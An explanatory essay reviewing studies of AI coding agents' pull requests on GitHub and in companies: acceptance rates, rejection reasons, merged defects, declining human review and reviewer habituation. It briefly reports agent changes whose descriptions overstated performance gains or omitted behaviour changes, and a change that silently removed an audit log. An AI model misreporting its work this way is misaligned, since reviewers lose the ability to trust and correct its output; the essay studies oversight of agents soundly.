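Many studies of agent pull requests use AIDev, a dataset from public GitHub projects. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) described a version with 932,791 requests from 116,211 projects, up to 1 August 2025. That version includes reviews, comments and edits for 33,596 requests to projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users star projects they like). The newest version adds Google Jules and has 71,677 requests to projects above the same star threshold, up to October 2025. Most of the figures below therefore describe agents that are more than a year old.

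AIDev identifies Devin's pull requests by the account that opens them, those from Codex, Copilot and Cursor by branch names that start with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", and Claude Code's by an added line naming Claude as co-author. This method can mistake human work for an agent's, because any user can choose such a branch name. It can also miss agents' work, because developers can turn off Claude Code's line or submit an agent's work as their own.

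Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, measured part of what this misses. They collected 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure settings, such as servers and access rules, between January 2025 and May 2026. Using signs like AIDev's, they identified 10,779 agent requests. They then searched the individual commits, the saved edits that make up a pull request, and found agent traces in another 27,842 requests. Without that search, most of these would have counted as human work, so a "human" comparison group may contain a fair amount of agent code.

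### How often do projects accept agents' changes?

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 Claude Code pull requests, from 157 projects and the tool's first two months, with an equal number that the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the human ones. The comparison is fairly strong because each developer's standing in the project is the same for both sets of requests.

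Li and colleagues' first AIDev paper found much larger gaps between agent and human requests in projects with at least 500 stars. The table compares its results with those of *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which used the newest version of AIDev. The middle column shows the first study's figures recalculated without requests that were still open.

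| Author of the request | Li and colleagues, all requests | Li and colleagues, closed requests only | Yu and colleagues, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.8% | 82.7% | not included |
| Codex | 65.3% | 75.4% | 82.9% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 61.6% | 65.4% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 70.5% | 52.4% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50.3% | 55.1% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 54.3% | 50.8% |
| Jules | not included | not included | 58.1% |

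Leaving out the open requests moves Copilot from well behind Devin to slightly ahead, because nearly 30% of Copilot's requests had no decision yet. The higher rates in the last column don't show that agents improved, since that sample includes smaller projects and reviewers had more time to decide on its requests.

Acceptance also depends on the type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that projects accepted 84.0% of agents' routine chores, 82.1% of their documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of attempts to make code faster. In the first AIDev paper, Codex had a higher acceptance rate than people on documentation, 88.6% compared with 76.5%. Agents may well be good at documentation, but reviewers may also be less strict about text because it can't crash the program.

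An average across all agents is particularly hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues found that projects merged 55.6% of agent requests with a co-author line disclosing the agent's help and 77.5% of those without one. Codex strongly affected this comparison because it wrote about half of the requests, rarely added the line and had the highest acceptance rate. Without Codex, the acceptance rate was 23.7 percentage points higher for requests with the line than for those without it.

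### Where the agent works and who can merge

Agents also tend to work on different projects from people. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, sampled projects of every size and found that Codex and Claude Code pull requests had higher merge rates than human ones. But about 75% of the Codex requests went to projects with no stars, compared with 40.5% of the human requests. Many projects without stars are probably personal ones, where the person who ran the agent also decides whether to merge. The median time to merge for merged Codex requests was half a minute.

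Barrak and colleagues separated the agent's effect on acceptance from the project's. Overall, projects merged 87.4% of requests with hidden agent involvement and 78.9% of human requests. Within the same project, however, the merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower for requests with hidden agent involvement than for human requests, and 10.4 points lower for openly labelled agent requests. Requests with hidden agent involvement had the higher overall rate because they were more common in projects that merged more requests of all kinds.

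The acceptance rate also varies with the account that opens the request. Barrak and colleagues found that projects merged 86.6% of Copilot's work when a developer submitted it and 70.3% when Copilot opened the request itself. This may be because developers discard poor results before submitting them, or because reviewers trust a colleague more than a bot.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines who merges agents' pull requests, using 1,262 requests from the newest version of AIDev that were meant to make software faster. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually submit through the developer's own account, and those developers merged their own agent's work in 81%, 95% and 84% of the merged cases, respectively. Copilot, Devin and Jules submit through bot accounts, so someone else has to merge their requests. Self-merging doesn't fully explain acceptance rates, since Cursor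 had the highest share of self-merges but only 42% of its closed requests were merged, against 73% for both Codex and Claude Code.

Of the 306 pull requests that developers merged from their own agents, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those fast merges had no written comment from a person. In one, the owner of the wavesurfer.js audio project merged a 19-line Codex change four minutes after opening it. The change was supposed to store results so that the program wouldn't have to recalculate them, but it never saved the data it later checked for. The program kept recalculating, yet the pull request still counts as a success.

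### Why do projects reject agents' changes?

A rejected request isn't necessarily bad work either. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 717 closed agent requests by hand, after excluding those that only bots had reviewed. Of the 353 rejected ones, 35.7% had visible signs that the agent had failed, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being a duplicate, being replaced by a newer change or going untouched for too long. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

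Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections substantially overstate agent error. That is probably right for some agents, but the share of rejections caused by agent failure could be anywhere from 35.7%, if none of the unexplained cases were agent failures, to 68.8%, if all of them were. Visible failures made up 47.8% of Codex's rejections but 24.2% of Devin's, which were more often for workflow reasons.

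Unexplained rejections are common elsewhere too. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of 480 rejected performance changes, and 37% of the rejections came within a day with no comment from a person. Devin closed 37 of its own requests with a standard message about inactivity. In the infrastructure data, Barrak and colleagues estimated that 75.4% of unmerged requests openly labelled as an agent's lacked a clear reason for the outcome, compared with 41.9% of unmerged human requests.

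An unexplained rejection may still be correct. Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce the improvements claimed in rejected requests that reported a measurement, and got 23 of the requests to run. Six of the claims held up, four partly held up and 13 failed. For 16 of the 23, an AI agent had to construct the test workload, so some claims might have held up better on the task their author had in mind. Even so, not all of the rejected requests were good work lost to a slow process.

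### How much human repair do merged changes need?

Peralta and colleagues also examined 364 merged pull requests and found visible human help in 15.4% of them. In half of those, the agent revised its own code after a reviewer gave feedback, and in the other half, a reviewer edited the code directly. The help mostly dealt with missing tests, CI settings and project conventions rather than the main function of the change. Another 79.1% of the pull requests had no visible feedback or repair, and the rest were unclear.

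Reviewers gave almost all their help to two agents, taking part in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and 25 of Devin's 107, but in only one of Codex's 167. Popescu and colleagues note that Codex opens a pull request only after a person approves, while Copilot can open a draft on its own. A developer may therefore have corrected Codex in a chat before GitHub had any record of the work, so the low count doesn't show that Codex needed less help.

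Other studies found more revision because they counted it differently. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, found that developers left an average of 74.1% of merged agent requests unmodified, so they changed about a quarter. Watanabe and colleagues found later changes in 45.1% of merged Claude Code requests and 41.5% of the matched human requests, and the amount of revision didn't differ significantly. Much of the revision is probably the ordinary work of getting any change accepted.

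Cynthia and colleagues found that less experienced contributors to a project were more likely to merge agent work without running CI checks. An unmodified merge can therefore mean that the code was ready or that nobody tested it.

### Where does the gap with human changes arise?

Qi and colleagues traced the gap through each step of review in five projects that received many requests from both people and agents. They compared 1,059 agent requests, nearly all from Devin, with 953 human requests from the first half of 2025.

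| Step | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Someone other than the author approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Once somebody had approved a request, it hardly mattered who wrote it. Qi and colleagues therefore locate the difference at the approval step, but their figures also point to a second cause. The overall rate combines requests merged with and without approval:

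Agents: 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.12 ≈ 0.33 + 0.08 = 0.41

People: 0.53 × 0.96 + 0.47 × 0.61 ≈ 0.51 + 0.29 = 0.80

Of the 39-point gap, about 18 points come from approved requests and 21 from requests merged without approval. In 88% of the unapproved human merges, people merged their own requests, which Devin's bot account couldn't do. Agents are slightly ahead, at 39% against 35%, if only merges by someone other than the author are counted. So more than half of the gap reflects people's ability to skip approval, and that part is weak evidence of a difference in code quality.

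The projects differed a lot. At Airbyte, other people approved only 17 of 162 human requests, compared with 72 of 169 agent requests. The project still merged 152 of the human requests because authors usually merged their own. At crewAI, the difference in acceptance came from approval, as other people approved 205 of 284 human requests but only 31 of 283 agent requests.

Two crewAI pull requests show that identical changes can have different outcomes. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, duplicated information sent to a language model. The only response was an AI-written review posted from a maintainer's account, and Devin closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

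A project's past merge rate for agent pull requests was also a good predictor of its later decisions. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of their agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance changes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. As with Dependabot's security updates, it's hard to tell whether this pattern reflects well-calibrated trust or just habit.

Reviewers did respond to the code, however. Qi and colleagues showed an AI judge 40 pairs of changes, one merged and one rejected, with each pair from the same agent and project, and hid the outcomes. The judge chose the merged change in 33 pairs, often because it was simpler. Some of the changes may have been improved during review before the judge saw them, and the judge may have seen the public outcomes in training.

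### How good work and lax review produce the same rate

The basic problem with the acceptance rate is that it combines the quality of the submitted work with the quality of the review:

acceptance rate = share of sound changes × chance that a sound change is merged + share of faulty changes × escape probability

Suppose two teams each merge 90% of the sound changes they receive. On the first team, 10% of the agent's changes are faulty and reviewers miss 10% of the faulty ones, so the acceptance rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. On the second team, 40% of the agent's changes are faulty and reviewers miss 70% of the faulty ones, so the acceptance rate is also 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82.

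The two teams have the same acceptance rate, but about 1% of the first team's merged changes are faulty, compared with 34% of the second team's. Better agents and weaker review can both raise the acceptance rate, so telling them apart also requires a measure of the defects found later. To estimate the escape probability, a team would also need to know how many faulty changes its reviewers stopped, which is hard to count when so many rejections have no recorded reason.

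### What happens after the merge?

Popescu and colleagues sampled merged code, taking 1,560 commits from each of five agents and the same number from people, and checked it after three days, one week and three weeks. They measured survival (whether the added lines were still there unchanged) and churn (the share of the affected code that later edits added or altered).

After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact. Every agent had a lower share at all three checks, and agents' code also had more churn. The differences were statistically significant but small. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.14 for survival and from about 0.04 to 0.29 for churn and deletions.

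Rewritten code isn't necessarily defective. Developers may have rewritten it to fix bugs, add features or tidy the format, and the researchers didn't separate these reasons. They also didn't count reverts, in which a team undoes a merged change. They tracked code from the agent's first commit in each pull request, so some of the early changes may have been made during review. The survival measure also wouldn't cover a change that only deletes code, like the one that removed the audit log, because it has no added lines to follow.

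Inspecting merged code for a particular kind of fault is a more direct approach. Barrak and colleagues looked for six wasteful or poorly organised patterns in cloud settings, such as oversized servers. They compared 2,645 agent requests with human requests from the same projects and found that 10.4% of the agent requests and 10.3% of the human requests introduced at least one new problem. The result was about the same for pairs in which both requests had been merged. This is decent evidence that agents did no worse on these problems, but the researchers didn't check whether the settings worked or were secure.

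Qi and colleagues came closest to counting defects that got past review. They reran 30 merged performance changes, comparing the old and new code on three sizes of task. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine gave no significant benefit or slowed the program. In 17 of the 28 cases where the pull request's own tests could run on the old code, they passed there too, so they could not show that the change had improved performance.

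Of the 30 changes, 14 altered the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs that it should have handled and that hadn't made the old code fail. The researchers chose changes that were easy to run in isolation and didn't rerun any changes written by people, so these figures aren't a general defect rate and don't show that agents are worse than people. Still, some faulty changes were merged. One change to java-util, a Java library, made a search faster on large collections but caused it to miss an entry when items had been added in descending order, and the project had to fix it later.

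## How much of the reviewing is still done by people?

In projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people, about three in ten of each show visible activity by a human reviewer. But reviewers write less about the agents' code, and about a quarter of what they write is commands to an agent. Inside companies, the number of pull requests has grown faster than the number of people who review them. Some companies have responded by reading less of the code, while others have let pull requests wait.

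### A headline that depends on the projects

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the review records of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents to popular projects in the AIDev dataset. They found that 61.38% had no recorded review and another 22.7% had been reviewed only by AI tools. The remaining 15.9% showed some sign of human participation.

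It would be easy to conclude that people have mostly stopped reviewing agents' work. But the figure means little without knowing how often people review each other's work, so the researchers also compared agent and human requests within the same projects:

| Recorded review | Agent requests (9,616) | Human requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI tools only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
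| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in 2,896 of the agent requests and 1,718 of the human ones, almost the same share of each. The low headline figure therefore comes mostly from projects outside this comparison, where people took part in only 2,454 of the other 23,980 agent requests (10.2%). Some of these projects may have only one active developer, who has nobody to discuss a change with.

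Equal participation doesn't prove equal scrutiny, because the records don't reliably show who read what. A maintainer can study every line of a diff and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues couldn't distinguish this from merging without reading, so they counted all requests without comments as unreviewed. Conversely, a comment of "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") counts as human participation even if its author never opened the diff.

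The large share of AI-only reviews is also weaker evidence than it looks. Some projects run an AI reviewer on every request, whether it comes from an employee, an outsider or an agent. Microsoft does this for .NET, its programming platform. An AI comment on such a request doesn't show that people stayed out of the review.

### What do people write in these reviews?

Agent and human requests differ most clearly in the comments people leave on them. In projects with both kinds of request, 25.9% of human comments on agent requests were commands to an agent, for example to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human requests. Across all 33,596 agent requests, the share was 28.4%. Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with a set of text rules, which matched manual labels for 96.5% of the 800 comments they checked.

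Another 8.5% of the comments on agent requests, and 4.8% of those on human requests, were commands to other automation, such as an instruction to rerun the tests. Excluding both kinds of command leaves 4,164 comments by people on agent requests and 4,128 on human requests. Because there were far more agent requests, that is 0.43 comments per agent request and 0.74 per human request. People took part in agent and human requests about equally often, but wrote about 40% fewer ordinary comments per agent request.

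A reviewer who gives an agent a command may still have read the change carefully. Someone who tells an agent to restore a deleted function has evidently looked at the diff, but a request to fix a failing test may be based only on the CI result. A reviewer who responds only to CI failures would have had nothing to ask for in the audit-log example.

Noticing the missing audit log also takes some knowledge of the rest of the system, such as whether anything else records who opened an account. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers visibly use such knowledge. Of 92,042 comments on agent requests in 2,034 projects, 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The odds of such a comment rose by about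 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in a project. Human requests showed a similar pattern.

The 6.5% is probably too low, because Farrag's method misses many such references. Still, most comments seem to concern the changed code itself. An earlier study of comments on agent requests, which Farrag summarises, found that correctness was the most common theme, followed by code reorganisation, documentation and style. None of its twelve themes covered knowledge of the wider project.

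### Does the person who ran the agent count as a reviewer?

The requests that Duma and colleagues studied date from before August 2025, and reviewing habits have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected the full pull request history of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, projects merged over 50% of agent requests without any human review. By February 2026, this fell to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human requests.

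The change extended beyond a few big projects. Among projects with agent requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Projects that skipped reviews also seemed to choose which ones to skip. They merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, but only 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change.

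This looks like good news, but a request counts as reviewed here even if the only person in the discussion is its author. For an agent request, that is usually the developer who ran the agent. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also broke down merged requests by who took part:

| People in the review discussion | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
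| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(These averages give every project equal weight and include the early months, so the first row is well above 12%.)

Whether agent requests get more independent review than human ones depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent requests had one, compared with 48.0% of human requests. If the agent is just a tool, the developer was checking their own work, and the agent figure falls to 25.4% while the human figure stays the same.

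Neither way of counting is right for every error. The developer who wrote the instruction is probably the best person to notice that the agent did something else. But if the instruction was a mistake, they are likely to repeat that mistake when they review the result. In an agent pipeline, the person who approves the change may not have written the instruction, as in the audit-log example.

A smaller, more recent sample is less encouraging. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 agent requests merged in May and June 2026, in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. No human reviewer was listed for 44.3% of them. This suggests that 12% is too low a figure for how often agents' changes reach users without a second person's review. It doesn't refute the downward trend, because the sample is small and may use a stricter definition of a reviewer.

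### A theory of why review gets shallower

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that records alone couldn't explain these patterns, so they built a causal theory from what developers write about review in blogs and on Reddit. They gathered 38,709 documents, had a language model label the ideas in a sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand 26 factors and 67 links between them. Most of the links run through two factors, how closely reviewers read and how skilled they are. In the theory, agents produce more code than people can read properly, so reviewers skim. Polished code makes them even less careful, although distrust of AI can make them read more closely. Even careful reviewers struggle when nobody can explain why the code was written as it was. And because people learn a codebase partly by reviewing it, shallow review leaves them less able to review the next change. Teams can interrupt this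 loop, for example by reserving human review for riskier changes. The theory is plausible, but its sources are opinions, some from vendors, and Agarwal and colleagues present the links as claims for others to test.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on the first link, from volume to shallower review, comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set engineers a twelve-month target in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

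The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, it had 3.1 times as many total pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer faced about twice as many requests.

The share of requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one human-written review comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

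These percentages hide some of the change, because the total grew so much. The table converts them into rough numbers for every 100 requests the company handled in early 2025:

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than before, commenting on about two thirds more requests, but the number of requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout and handled the extra work by approving more requests without comment. These silent approvals roughly doubled.

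Some of the remaining review was quite thorough. He and colleagues compared requests that the company labelled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-authored requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

The company also saw no obvious drop in quality. Teams didn't undo a larger share of merged changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden increase in broken code, but weak evidence about less noticeable damage such as the missing audit log, which wouldn't have changed either measure.

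### How quickly does a review queue grow?

The company could hardly have carried on as before, as a simple calculation shows. If ten people each set aside five hours a week for review and a proper review takes 25 minutes, they can review 120 requests a week, which is comfortable if 100 arrive.

Now apply the company's growth. There are 310 requests a week and 15 reviewers, who can handle 180. Another 130 requests join the queue every week, so after a month more than 500 are waiting. The team has three ways to stop this without turning requests away:

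- Each reviewer spends 8.6 hours a week on review instead of five.
- Each review takes 14.5 minutes instead of 25.
- The team merges 42% of the requests without human review.

The last option is less risky than it sounds if the team can tell which requests are safe. Suppose a proper review misses one fault in five. If the 42% of requests that skip review are as faulty as the rest, the chance that a fault gets past this stage rises from 0.2 to 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.2 ≈ 0.54. If the team sorts requests so that the skipped ones contain only a tenth of the faults, the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. But the team could easily misjudge a request called "remove email logging" as safe.

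Delays also grow before a team runs out of capacity. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, review times vary, and one reviewer deals with them in order:

average weeks from request to finished review = 1 ÷ (requests the reviewer can handle per week − requests that arrive per week)

A reviewer who can handle 20 requests a week and receives 14 takes an average of just under seven working hours to finish each one after it arrives. If 18 arrive, an increase of 29%, the average triples to 20 working hours, or half a week.

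### Reading less or waiting longer

Many companies seem to have accepted longer waits for review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, August 2026 version) compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records from 718 customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but completed work items didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to review, which took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often after firms adopted agents.

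The paper's November revision uses data up to August 2026 from 655 firms, and Woodruff (2026) gives the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval by 56.1%. Firms also shifted people's time, putting an estimated 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into review. That is about 6% more review labour per request (1.434 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 1.06), so on average human effort roughly kept pace with the number of requests.

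Woodruff, a software developer, had written two days earlier that most teams respond to the extra code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Withdrawing it seems right for these firms, although companies that pay to track their engineering work may well be more disciplined than most. The firm with the doubling target had a particular reason to keep requests moving, because it measured success by the number merged.

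The extra comments and revisions are harder to interpret than the labour figures. Some of the comments come from AI reviewers, 23.3% according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version. The article also reports that the share of requests sent back for changes nearly doubled from 13%, while the requests got no bigger. This could mean that agents submit worse code, or that reviewers have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated changes caused outages, the engineer's company began requiring a senior colleague to approve all AI-written code.

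Public data shows a similar gap between code written and software released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that agents working alongside a developer raised pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%. They attribute this gap to the steps that people still perform, including review. They infer this from how the gains shrink at each stage, so the study supports the idea of a human bottleneck but doesn't show how much of it is review.

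Hiring more reviewers may not help much in the short run. According to Woodruff's account of the November revision, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and a new employee takes time to learn it. Firms therefore have a strong incentive to speed up review in other ways. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger increase by letting models approve more changes. Time to approval would fall whether managers did this or made the code easier to check through better tests and smaller changes.

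## Do reviewers look less closely as they get used to agents?

Reviewers might start to skim because their queue is growing, or because they have approved fifty of an agent's changes without trouble and expect none from the next. Records from 2025 show that people who kept reviewing agents' pull requests approved more often over time and commented less. Habituation could explain that pattern, but so could better code, and the researchers didn't measure code quality. The most direct evidence of inattention comes from the permission prompts that coding agents show as they work. In one large test, people approved most of the dangerous commands planted in these prompts.

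### Why people stop checking machines

Psychologists studied this problem before coding agents existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and described two related effects. Automation complacency occurs when people monitor an automated system less closely because other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias occurs when people tend to rely on an automated aid even when it is wrong, so they overlook problems it didn't flag or follow its bad advice. Both effects could have influenced the person who approved the deletion of the audit log after being reassured by the review agent's verdict.

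Both experts and beginners were prone to complacency and automation bias. Simple practice didn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Just telling reviewers to be careful will probably not help much.

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched a series of displays for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

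People seem to miss rare targets mostly because their judgement changes. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that rare targets are about as easy to tell apart from their surroundings as common ones, but people want more evidence before they report one. Several of the experiments they review found a stronger effect when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, because people come to expect nothing after a long run of correct "nothing there" answers. Reviewers learn to expect nothing in a similar way when merged changes cause no trouble, or when nobody notices the faults in them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute more of the effect to attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

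Better agents could make reviewers worse at spotting faults and still reduce the number that get through. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, participants would miss about 35 targets in 1,000 displays that contained 500, and about three in 1,000 displays that contained 10. It's unclear how well these figures carry over to code, because an airport screener knows what a weapon looks like, while a code reviewer often doesn't know what kind of fault to expect.

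### Silent approval is older than agents

Reviewers were already approving many changes without comment. At the company with the doubling target, they did so for about half of all requests before the target existed. In public projects, Watanabe and colleagues found that developers merged most requests from humans without revision.

Approving a change without comment can be reasonable, since the change may be tiny or the reviewer may have already discussed it with the author. It is more useful to ask whether the same reviewer comments less after more exposure to agents, which requires following individual reviewers over time.

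### Four hundred repeat reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used the AIDev dataset to study the 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. Their 11,429 reviews spanned about seven months of 2025, with a median of 17 per reviewer. The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. They also pooled all the reviews and sorted them into tenths, from reviewers' first encounters with agents' requests to their latest.

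| Measure | Comparison | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approval rate | First and last tenths | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | First and last tenths | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | First and last tenths | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | First and last tenths | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median time from opening to review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

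Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points also wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with a stable approval rate wrote about as much as before.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, so requests spent longer in the queue but got less active inspection. They recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. Their explanation may be right, but the latency figure doesn't help us judge it. Latency counts from when a request opens, so a request that sits unread overnight can have the same latency as one that a reviewer studies for ten hours.

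### Better code would leave the same traces

The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't measure the code's quality. As with the acceptance rate, better code and laxer review would look alike, and the code may have improved, since all four agents in the main comparison received updates during 2025. The researchers checked that the typical request hadn't become smaller, but a change's size doesn't show whether it is correct.

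They also argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. This seems mistaken, because the practical benefit of trusting a source is being able to check it less. A fall in effort therefore doesn't rule out sensible trust.

The approval rate can also rise without a fall in change requests. On GitHub, a reviewer can file a review as an approval, a request for changes or just a comment, and the approval rate is the share of approvals among all three. By subtraction, comment-only reviews fell from 60.9% in the first tenth to 52.0% in the last. That drop accounts for 8.9 of the 14.5 points by which the approval rate rose, and a fall in change requests accounts for the other 5.6.

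A reviewer's approval rate can therefore rise without the reviewer approving any more requests. Suppose a reviewer used to leave two comments, each as a separate review, before approving a request, and now leaves only one. Approvals rise from one in three reviews to one in two, although every request is approved in both cases. This matters especially for agents because about a quarter of people's comments on agent requests are commands to an agent. An agent that needs fewer commands would push the rate up.

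Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time passing. They fitted a model to each person's reviews and found that the number of earlier reviews predicted approval, while the date hardly did. But a reviewer's number of earlier reviews rises as time passes, and 17 reviews are very few for separating the two effects.

### Did people become more lenient towards everyone?

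For comparison, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human requests in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' requests 30.7% of the time and people's requests 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about ten points higher. The rate for agents reached 41.7% in July.

This is fairly good evidence against a general loss of standards. But it can't rule out that agents started writing better code, which would also raise their approval rate without changing the rate for humans. It is also unclear why approval of human requests fell. Developers may have started giving the easy tasks to agents, leaving human requests that were harder to approve.

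The comparison also has less data towards the end. The July figure for human requests, 22.2%, comes from only 207 reviews. Only 26 of the 728 people who had reviewed both kinds of request had enough agent reviews in both periods to compare each person with themselves over time, so the monthly rates could partly reflect who was reviewing.

Results for individual agents are also inconclusive. Copilot's 9.1-point rise in approval was the only one clearly different from zero. Devin's was 3.8 points, and Codex and Cursor barely changed. But among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by about nine points for Copilot, Devin and Codex. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, but it could equally mean that all three agents had improved.

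### Did the comments get worse?

Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but their comments stayed about as specific, whereas growing carelessness might have made them vaguer. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a September follow-up to Yu's earlier study, examined 10,104 inline comments by the same group of reviewers. It measured how varied the vocabulary was, how evenly comments spread their words, how often they referred to specific code, and whether they asked for something to be done. None of these measures declined steadily with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words.

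The follow-up then used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to text so that similar texts get similar numbers. For each reviewer, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the early comments and of the late ones, then measured the distance between the two averages. The typical distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they randomly shuffled the same reviewer's comments. Reviewers' comments had changed more than chance would explain, but each reviewer's had changed in a different direction.

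It's hard to see this drift as a measure of inattention, because a reviewer who moved from database code to web pages would show it too. The researchers also trained a small model to guess whether five comments in a row came from a reviewer's early or late period. It scored 0.74 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "late". They suggest using the drift to monitor habituation, but a company would first need to show that the drift predicts missed faults.

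Changes in approval rates tended to come before changes in how specific reviewers' comments were, and there was little sign of the reverse. Approval rates may therefore give managers an earlier warning, and those who wait for the comments to get worse may notice too late.

### How can coverage rise at the same time?

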